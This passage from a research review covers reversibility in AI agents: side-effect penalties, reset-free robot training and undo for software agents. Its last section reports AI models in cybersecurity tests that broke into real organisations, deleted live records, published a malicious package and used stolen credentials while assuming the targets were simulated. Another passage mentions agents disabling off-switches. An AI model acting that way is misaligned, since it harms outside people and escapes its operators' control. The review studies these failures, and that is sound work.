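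In the maze, the classifier marked everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. This helped by narrowing the agent's search, but the same classifier would mislead an agent with a different goal. The classifier may make the opposite error when an agent first meets a trap late in training. It may mistake the trap for an ordinary state, in which case the agent won't ask for help for a long time.

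### Counting how often the agent comes back

The most direct estimate simply counts returns. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a table with one entry Φ for every action in every state. After each action, the agent has K steps to get back to the state it acted in. If it does, y = 1, and otherwise y = 0. The entry then changes to

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + αy.

With α = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, an entry of Φ that starts at 0.1 needs 219 returns in a row to reach 0.9. The agent loses λ(1 − Φ) in reward for each action, so it is penalised more for actions it rarely undoes. The agent's habits also distort Φ. If it walks straight to its goal, it never returns to any square on the way, so its best moves look irreversible.

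Sorstkins and colleagues also gave their agents a rollback, in which the simulator returns the agent to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected. They tested the parts of their method separately on two small tasks, over 100,000 episodes each. One is a walk along a cliff, where the agent loses 100 points if it falls, and the other is the simulated taxi that Fruit and colleagues also used.

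| Agent | Cliff: reward | Cliff: falls per episode | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −400 | 2.209 | −1,653 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −428 | 2.378 | −1,686 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −175 | 0.004 | −552 | 0.03 |
| Penalty, rollback and stronger corrections | −180 | 0.004 | −567 | 0.07 |

The full method reduced falls by 99.8%, but the reduction came from the rollback. The reversibility penalty alone slightly worsened performance on both tasks, and adding it to the rollback didn't help. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to frequent resets and to the penalty treating harmless moves as hazards.

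The rollback's success is also weaker evidence of learning than the percentages suggest. The full method's gain of 220 points on the cliff almost exactly equals the penalty avoided by preventing 2.2 falls at 100 points each. In the taxi task, the agents used about 110 rollbacks per episode, roughly the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took. It seems that the agents kept proposing bad actions and the simulator cancelled them. A robot that has dropped a cube on the floor cannot use rollback to undo the drop.

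Such a table is also hard to scale. The cliff task needs 192 entries and the taxi task 3,000, but a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it would never count a return. With a table, the agent also can't apply what it learns about one state to similar states. Even between these two tasks, the best settings differed. The cliff task worked best with a two-step window and a pessimistic starting value for Φ, while the taxi task worked best with an optimistic starting value and a window of zero steps, which leaves no time to return.

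### Penalising lost options

The estimates so far concern the way back to a particular state. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many other states the agent can no longer reach. Their relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where R is the reachability measure defined earlier, x runs over all states and |S| is the number of states. The agent's reward at each step becomes r − βd, where β sets the weight of the penalty. Pushing the box into a corner now costs more than pushing it into the open, because the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

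The measure was meant to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but it does so only weakly. Suppose a state records only which vases are intact, and γ = 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking a hundred gives almost exactly 1, so the other ninety-nine vases together add about as much penalty as the first. Weighting some states more than others, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest for other reasons, might correct this.

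Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the best achievable value under the i-th extra reward and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

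R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could earn 10 under one extra reward and 6 under another that depends on a vase. Breaking the vase reduces the 6 to 0. The penalty is λ × 6/16, or about 0.25 at the default λ of 0.67.

The designer doesn't have to know which goals matter. Turner and colleagues chose the extra rewards at random, and five were enough in their grid worlds. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals will probably stay able to achieve the right one.

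### What to compare the world with

Both penalties depend heavily on the baseline. Comparing the present state with the starting state makes the agent responsible for everything that has changed since the start. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

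Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent no longer interferes with the customer, but it may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

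Stepwise inaction compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, which removes both incentives. On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks some steps later, when the baseline already includes the broken vase. The calculation therefore has to project the outcomes of both acting and doing nothing, assuming the agent stays idle afterwards. A weakness remains when doing nothing is disastrous. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty.

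The designer also has to decide whether to penalise only losses in what the agent can do, or gains as well. An agent that disables its off-switch can do more afterwards than one that has been shut down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from resisting correction. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five grid worlds. The table shows whether the agent achieved the best outcome in each:

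| Agent | Leaves the crate movable | Avoids a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Doesn't block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, original version | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
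| AUP, learned without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so the table supports those design choices more than AUP itself. The agent in the last row also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Without a model, AUP missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues likewise used a perfect model to predict the results of inaction. They also chose each penalty's weight using a score of the designer's true preferences, which a designer wouldn't have in practice.

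Larger worlds need penalties that require less computation. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means a million pairs for only 1,000 states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark, a game in which patterns of living cells can spread chaotically when the agent disturbs them, and concluded that neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation (AUP) was ready for worlds of that size. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied AUP to the game with a single extra reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

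Recent papers still use these penalties in modified form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty for language-model agents, but replace its Q-values with scores from a group of overseers and adjust the penalty's weight as failures occur. Violation rates closely matched the targets they chose. Because the overseers can score anything, this result supports the form of the penalty but not reversibility as a measure of harm.

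### Irreversible is not the same as bad

Even in these small worlds, irreversible events are not always harmful. The customer has to eat the sushi, and some boxes in Sokoban have to be pushed against a wall. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and so removed every other option. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

The formal definition of reversibility also does not account for harm. In the cliff task, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so stepping off the edge from the start square counts as perfectly reversible, although the agent loses 100 points. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies the actions of software agents, gives a more realistic example, in which readers may remember a public message after its author deletes it.

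Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend starting the veto threshold at 0.5 and lowering it until the agent can do its job. This worked in Turf because a path existed that did no damage. But a threshold separates actions only by how hard they are to undo, and a broken egg is as impossible to mend as a broken vase, so any threshold that lets the agent make an omelette also lets it break the vase.

Better baselines stop the agent from treating the customer's meal as an effect of its own actions, but they don't show whether the changes the agent does cause are good or bad.

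A penalty is more flexible than a ban because the task reward can justify an irreversible step. Suppose an omelette is worth 1, a short cut past the vase is worth 0.05, and breaking either an egg or a vase carries the same penalty. Any penalty between 0.05 and 1 gives the right behaviour in both cases. But if breaking the vase gained the agent 1.5, no penalty would protect it and still allow the omelette. The penalty works only when harmful steps already earn less reward than necessary ones, yet designers use these penalties because they don't trust the reward function. The agent also needs a task reward alongside the penalty. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty alone stopped succeeding at their task in every run.

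*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) also treats a yes-or-no test as sometimes insufficient, and calculates the cost of undoing an action. The agent can then refer the decision to a person if it has no guaranteed way back at an acceptable cost. The method handles slow or high-cost returns well, but it would miss the harm when the robot arm swings into someone, because the arm can still return at low cost.

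*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm directly. It subtracts β times the rate at which an action does harm, compared with a reference action, from the action's expected outcome. The penalty therefore covers reversible harm and does not apply to harmless irreversible steps. The drawback is that someone has to define harm and supply data about it, which using reversibility was supposed to make unnecessary.

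*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and similar penalties protect the agent's own options rather than other people's. If a robot locks someone out of a room and keeps the key, its own options hardly change, because it can still open the door. Turner and colleagues argue that options for different goals are correlated, but their argument covers only goals that the robot itself might pursue, not those of the person locked out.

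Recent work on software agents treats reversibility as one measure among several. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action by whether the system can restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches anyone beyond the user, and whether it gives someone new access. *Can You Undo It?* likewise classifies reversibility separately from severity and from whether the agent has permission to act.

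## Trials on physical robots

On physical robots, researchers can measure how much time and labour resets take, as well as how often a robot needs them.

### Tasks that reset one another

A robot that practises several tasks can sometimes use one task to set up another. In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-fingered hand on a robot arm this way. The hand had to pick up a three-pronged object and turn it to a chosen angle in its palm. It often dropped the object, and in earlier work a person or a specially programmed second robot had to put it back.

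They split the job into four tasks, each with its own policy and reward. At regular intervals, a set of hand-written rules called a task graph read the object's position from a motion-capture system and picked the next task:

- If the object is on the table and off-centre, move it to the centre. If that has just failed, disturb the object and try again.
- If it is in the centre, lift it.
- If the hand has lifted it, flip the hand so that the object rests in the palm.
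- If it is in the palm, turn it.

When the robot dropped the object, it went back to an earlier task, which it also needed to practise. Each policy only has to leave the object where the next one can begin, so no single policy has to reach the start state from everywhere. In simulated versions of such tasks, an agent with a single return policy, as in Leave No Trace, never reached the later stages.

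The real hand trained for about 60 hours without a manual reset and reached a success rate of about 70%. That figure may overstate how well it could turn the object, because under the criterion in the paper's appendix, a run is a success once the object is in the hand and facing up. In the main text, success at turning depends on the final angle. The same robot also learned to insert a pipe into a fitting on a wall, with over 60% success after about 25 hours.

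### Doing and undoing from camera images

Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, did not use motion capture. Their method, MEDAL++, extends MEDAL to camera images. A person first records 50 demonstrations of a task and 50 of undoing it. The robot then alternates between the task policy and the return policy, running each for 200 steps. The task policy's reward comes from a classifier that learns to distinguish the final images of the demonstrations from the robot's own images, so nobody has to program a reward.

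They compared the results with a policy that only imitated the demonstrations, using 50 trials per task:

| Task | Imitation only | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Part of the gain came from learning to try again after a missed grasp. The comparison doesn't include a robot that someone reset by hand after every attempt, so it can't show how much learning the robot lost by practising alone.

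Each task took 10 to 30 hours of training. A person reset the scene often during the first half hour and then about once an hour. At roughly 3.5 steps per second, an hour is about 12,600 steps, so the real robot was reset about twice as often as the paper's simulated robots. Sharma and colleagues say the robot can get stuck even in a reversible state, because it explores too poorly to find the way out.

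### Practising whatever the scene allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Find Something You Can't Do* that a robot able to restore any scene would already have many of the skills it is supposed to be learning. Their system, FIND, therefore looks at the scene left by the last attempt and picks a task that is possible from there.

The robot has eight tasks in four reversible pairs: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking two cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at a camera image and works out which tasks are possible. The designers wrote the list of tasks and the conditions for each one in advance. FIND then chooses among the possible tasks at random, with weights

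w = max(ε, 1 − p),

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at that task, and ε is a small minimum that keeps every task in use. If two tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90% and 40% of the time, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises the weaker one six times out of seven.

After each attempt, the same model compares images from before and after and judges whether the task succeeded. In separate tests, it correctly judged 96 of 100 scenes and all 100 image pairs. Its judgment updates p and serves as the reward. The robot's main policy, a pretrained vision-language-action model, stays fixed. A small network learns corrections to the policy's movements, and the robot applies a correction only when its estimated value is high enough.

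Across five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. The improvement was much smaller without the preference for weak tasks or without the check on corrections. Human assessors scored 160 attempts at each checkpoint of each run.

In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. An object had landed in an awkward pose in 21 cases, the objects were hard to separate in 7, and an object was out of reach in only 2. Some policy could probably have recovered from many of the 28 cases in the first two groups, but this robot's training data had barely covered such positions. Gupta and colleagues' robot hand ran far longer, with a single object and a task designed for recovering from drops. FIND's task list has no recovery tasks, and Fang and colleagues suggest adding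 them in future work.

### Automatic reset routines

Researchers also need resets when they test a finished policy. *AutoEval* (2025) used a learned return policy to keep a robot running tests for 24 hours. A person stepped in three times to reposition objects or an arm that had fallen after a motor failure. *AutoEval* assumes that each intervention takes a minute and that someone responds within 30 minutes by day and 8 hours at night. On those assumptions, the three interventions take three minutes of human work, and the robot loses about five hours of testing.

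A single return policy is harder to learn for longer tasks, because an attempt can fail at any stage. If a robot has to put a lemon in a drawer, it may stop with the drawer open, the lemon on the table, or the lemon shut inside. In *From Rollout to Reset*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train separate policies for small steps such as opening the drawer, and a language model plans which ones to use. The system also keeps a record of the whole attempt, because a lemon in a closed drawer is hidden from the cameras.

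The system restored the scene in 76% of 100 trials, compared with 52% for AutoEval's approach of learning one return policy per task. On three new tasks, its success rate was 74.7%, compared with 1.3% for AutoEval's approach. It cut operator time by 72% compared with resetting everything by hand. The system's own check of whether a reset had worked was wrong 9% of the time, and an undetected failure would spoil the next trial.

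In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote the reset routines for two-armed robots, with human feedback during a one-time set-up. The agents then improved the robots' policies by themselves on up to eight stations. In simulation, three coding agents all managed to push a T-shaped block into place, but two of them failed on the real version of the task, where friction and the block's movements varied between trials.

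### What an attempt costs

Papers define "robot time" differently, and the reported figure can leave out most of the labour. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed one session of 200 cable-routing attempts. The robot's recorded movements lasted 104 minutes, but the session took 5.2 hours. The other 208 minutes, about one per attempt, were spent on resets, placing objects and pauses. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tests policies on a set of low-cost arms, likewise identifies resetting the scene as its main manual step.

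A manual reset can also improve practice, because the person chooses where the next attempt starts. One policy in Ankile and colleagues' work succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. Starting from untried positions and those where the policy had recently failed worked better than spreading the same number of attempts evenly. A robot that always returns to a convenient start state would miss this benefit.

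Telrandhe and Sharma directly measured the time, total joint movement and human help used in each attempt by a cube-moving arm practicing unattended. They compared two rules for requesting help. Under the feasibility rule, the arm attempts whichever task the cube's position allows and asks for help only if the cube is out of place. Under the retry limit, it also asks after two failures in a row. Both policies were frozen, so the arm was not learning.

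| | Feasibility rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 (30.9 minutes) | 2 (20.1 minutes) |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Execution time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint movement per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

With only five sessions, neither the difference in success rate (p = 0.21) nor the difference in lost time (p = 0.40) was statistically significant.

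The gap in human time is also weak evidence about the rules. Human time under the retry limit was 10.4 seconds per success, including 7.1 seconds for cubes knocked out of reach, which can happen under both rules. A single repair took 130 seconds, about 60% of all the human time under the retry limit. Unnecessary stops caused by the limit took only 0.8 seconds per success.

The retry limit saved no robot time, probably because failures didn't come in runs. Placements succeeded 8 times out of 13 right after a failure, compared with 28 out of 47 overall. If the chance of success is the same each time, past failures are no reason to ask for help, but 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of one failure on the next attempt.

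Checking results and moving the arm back to a fixed pose between attempts took about another quarter of the robot's time. The arm had to be moved because the placing policy had failed all five times it started from where the last attempt had ended. The CRONOS models had the same weakness.

### Putting a price on practice

In full, the scheduler that Telrandhe and Sharma propose would maximise what the robot gains minus what its attempts cost:

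J = E[Σₙ (Gₙ − λₜtₙ − λ_d dₙ − λₕhₙ)].

Here Gₙ is the competence gained from attempt n, tₙ is its duration, dₙ is the joint movement and hₙ is the number of human interventions. The weights λ reflect how much the operator wants to avoid each of the last three. If the weights are all zero, those three quantities don't affect the schedule. While the policies are frozen, there is no competence to gain, so Gₙ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

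They have replayed a simple version of this cost-aware scheduler's decision rule on the logs, but have not yet run the scheduler on the arm. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds, and they valued a success at 50 seconds of robot time. If human and robot seconds count equally, help is worth requesting only when it raises the chance of success by at least about 17 percentage points.

The estimated benefit of help was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never triggered a request. The result would have been the same with no penalty for using human time. The replay therefore suggests that the retry limit's extra calls were unnecessary, but it can't show whether penalizing the use of human time leads to better decisions. Testing this would require a task in which some states are much more likely than others to lead to failure. The planned hardware test will run each of four schedulers,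 including the two rules already tried, for 20 ten-minute sessions.

### Wear, drift and uncounted help

Physical trials expose problems that simulators usually leave out. Telrandhe and Sharma had to reseat a part of the arm's wrist after two of their five short sessions. They use joint movement to estimate wear, but have not yet checked it against motor current or temperature.

Conditions can also change without anything breaking. Ankile and colleagues cite a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but in none of 8 from the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the lab. The usual theory assumes fixed transition probabilities, but on a real robot, a return path that once worked may no longer be reliable.

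Most of these trials used one robot and a few familiar objects, in a workspace arranged so that the tasks could follow one another. They also relied on support that a count of manual resets omits:

| Trial | Human help while running | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | None in about 60 hours | Motion capture, hand-written task graph, scripted arm positions for lifting, a hand built for long use |
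| Sharma and colleagues | A reset about every hour | 100 demonstrations per task, a scripted arm reset every 1,000 steps |
| Fang and colleagues | 30 interventions in 6 hours | 400 demonstrations, a pretrained policy, a fixed list of reversible tasks |
| Xiao and colleagues | None after set-up | Human feedback on the reset routines, limits on movement and grip force |
| Telrandhe and Sharma | 11 interventions in 51 minutes | 119 demonstrations, a hand-tuned cube detector, automatic return to a fixed pose |

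Xiao and colleagues' robots have force limits, so a bad grasp stalls instead of breaking something. Without these limits, someone running the same policies might have to repair the robot as well as reset the scene.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a backup controller can also hide a policy's decline, because the combined system keeps working while the backup takes over more often. They recommend recording every use of a fallback and every blocked action, along with manual resets.

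## Evidence from software agents acting on real systems

Files are usually easier to reset than the objects on a robot's table, because a saved copy is identical to the original and takes a fraction of a second to restore. But agents built on large language models also send emails, make payments and edit databases that other people are using, and restoring a saved copy can't undo all of these actions.

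*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides a software agent's state into its context and the changes it has made to the outside world. The context is the running record of instructions, reasoning and results that the model reads before each step. The agent can always return to an earlier context by deleting everything after it, but whether it can undo its changes to the outside world depends on what they were. Rolling back only the context can cause new mistakes, because an agent with no record of sending an email may send it again.

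The guarantee about context covers a single run, but many agents keep notes, permissions and learned routines from one run to the next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that information from a deleted record can survive in records derived from it. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving such information than to recovering from errors in it.

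### Classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

| Class | What going back takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Exactly undoable | An inverse action | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | A further action that leaves an acceptable but different state | Correcting an email, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
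| Irreversible | Nothing works, or the cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

Compensating for an action does not necessarily restore the original state. An agent that cancels a ticket for a fee can book another one, but it does not get the fee back. If the state includes the bank balance, the booking is irreversible by the formal definition, yet the agent can still start the task again, as the robot arm could with a scratched cube.

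Suppose a user changes their mind halfway through a task. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a compensable action conflicts with the new request, no planning method can avoid compensating for it. If an irreversible action conflicts, the agent can't fully meet the request. Both results follow from the definitions, so their usefulness in practice depends on how accurately the actions are labeled. They suggest that designers could give tools a way to cancel what they have done and could leave irreversible steps until last.

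*Can You Undo It?* uses the same four classes and adds a fifth, "hard to recover", between compensable and irreversible. It covers actions that only a person, an outside process or unlimited effort can put right, so it includes many cases that would need a manual reset. The paper also gives three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has saved the earlier state in full.
- The agent can write that state back without another person's help.
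- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of changes may meet the first requirement even if the agent lacks permission to write anything back. The earlier example of a deleted public message can meet the first two requirements but fail the third.

The same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another, so a single label for an action such as "close tab" would be wrong in some of them. In one test, an agent closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

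The paper's draft list classes 62% of its 536 tools as having no effect and 21% as irreversible, though these figures are preliminary. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 labels with help from an AI model. He agreed with 75 and chose a less recoverable class for 67, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

### Restoring a file without erasing later work

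Even a perfect saved copy can do damage if someone else has been working in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* compares three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

| Since the agent's edit | Put the old file back | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
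| Someone has edited another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone has edited the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The same thing happened in a database, where the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table destroyed that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

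This return is a complete success under the formal definition of a reversible action. But when other people are also working on the system, a better target is the state the world would be in if the agent hadn't made its edit, which is similar to Krakovna and colleagues' inaction baseline.

Undoing an agent's actions also failed in Git, a system that records successive versions of a project. In one case, the agent saved a version and a colleague saved a later one. The usual undo command then removed the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's. In another case, undoing the agent's version restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

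These experiments are very small. The file test used four variants of a synthetic text, and the Git and database tests covered 16 scenarios with two texts each. The scenarios targeted suspected weak points, and no two people edited at the same time. The results show that an undo can destroy other people's work, but not how often this happens.

### When a confirmation goes missing

An agent may also not know what it needs to undo. Suppose it charges a customer for a subscription and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Trying again charges the customer twice if the first payment went through, and stopping leaves the subscription unpaid if it didn't. The agent could easily handle either case if it knew which one it was in. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent faced the same problem when both possible environments had a way home but it couldn't tell which environment it was in.

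*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could recover from a lost confirmation by running each workflow in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. Recovery here meant finishing the job with no duplicate or missing effects, not returning to a start state. Agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 47% of the cases they could complete normally.

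The main study contains 2,880 pairs, but they come from only 12 workflows, two small Llama models and imitation services. A follow-up used two larger hosted models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. When software repeated every failed request, the larger models recovered in 21% and 22% of cases, compared with 43% for the Llama models under the same rule. A more capable model doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself.

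Recovery depended most on whether the service could detect a repeated request. On five workflows where it couldn't, simply retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials. When Sah and colleagues gave all 12 services a way to detect repeats, and the agents attached an identifier to each request, the hosted models recovered in 97% of cases, compared with 33% when they used the same identifiers with the original services. The 47% figure therefore reflects the mix of services in the benchmark at least as much as the agents' ability.

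Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues compared four methods on the four workflows where a fault could plausibly interrupt a change partway:

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local log, then retry | 77% | 0% | 46% |
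| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking the state first helped a great deal when the change was already complete. When the change was only partly complete, checking succeeded in just one workflow, where the agent could see that a new service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In the other workflows, part of the state was hidden from the agent, or the agent had no permitted way to repair what it found. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main study, so these results are exploratory.

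### Checkpoints, vetoes and requests for approval

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint system that saves the agent's context and environment together, so that the two still match after a rollback. The system makes a checkpoint each time the model decides what to do. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context and adds the note. It reuses logged results from earlier tool calls instead of running the tools again, so it doesn't repeat any effects they had elsewhere.

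Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Both models completed more assignments with AgentRewind than when they continued from the current state or restarted from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts.

AgentRewind can restore only the files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services. Because most of the work in the assignments takes place in those files, the results provide little evidence about agents that handle bookings or payments.

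Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for choosing how far to go back when a user's request changes. The agent returns to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs of simulated office and travel tasks, the rule gave results about as good as starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. The tools were also simulated, and each was labeled with its class, such as compensable or irreversible.

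When no checkpoint covers an action's effects, a system can block the action beforehand, as the return policy does in Leave No Trace. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written table of how to undo each tool's effects, instead of the learned Q-value used in Leave No Trace. Before a call that would change something, POLAR looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores the sequence by its weakest step. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensating step scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.8.

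On simulated customer-service tasks, this blocking improved the average task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models did better at airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest model's average reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the same tasks, and five of the six models did worse in retail. One possible reason for the declines is that a customer-service agent often has to take actions it can't undo. Kang and colleagues add that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

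Asking a person is safer than blocking everything, but it takes up a lot of their time. *Can You Undo It?* replays recorded benchmark runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count how often a cautious rule would have made it stop and ask. Under the rule, the agent must ask before any action that it can't exactly undo and before steps that might leak data. It would have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question.

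### How often agents do things they can't undo

Anthropic can observe some of what its customers' agents do with its Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

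This is much lower than the 21% that *Can You Undo It?* classifies as irreversible, but that figure counts tools rather than actions. A coding agent may read and edit files hundreds of times for every message it sends. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and agents that make many small calls are overrepresented.

A small share of actions can still affect many tasks. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. In practice, such calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so many agents would make none while others would make them often. Anthropic looked at calls individually, so it can't tell how the irreversible ones were distributed across tasks.

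Claude also assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented people from checking the underlying data. Some of the actions may have been simulated. An action that looks reversible from a single call may not be, since the call rarely shows whether a backup exists or who has already seen the result. The 0.8% is a useful first estimate of how often agents take obviously irreversible actions, but the true rate of irreversible actions could be much higher.

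### Test environments that reached real systems

Resetting a test environment restores only what is inside it. Companies test the hacking ability of AI models in simulated networks that they can discard after each run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left some of these environments connected to the internet, although Claude had been told that it had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of them. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and said that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

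In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted live records. Four separate runs attacked the same company. Starting a new run reset the agent but did not repair the company's systems. The company could recover the records only if it had its own backups, and no backup could undo the disclosure of the data.

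It also took a long time for anyone to learn that repairs were needed. The earliest of the first three incidents was in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the activity, and Anthropic began working with them on repairs. By then, a company that keeps backups for 30 days would have had none from before an attack in April.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python users get their software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it, and Claude had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Removing the package restored PyPI, but other people's computers had already acted on the change, so the third requirement for exact restoration could no longer be met.

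An agent that believes someone will reset its surroundings has little reason to avoid irreversible actions. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures that led the models to believe the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A third model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, but kept going in most reruns.

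The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its test of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

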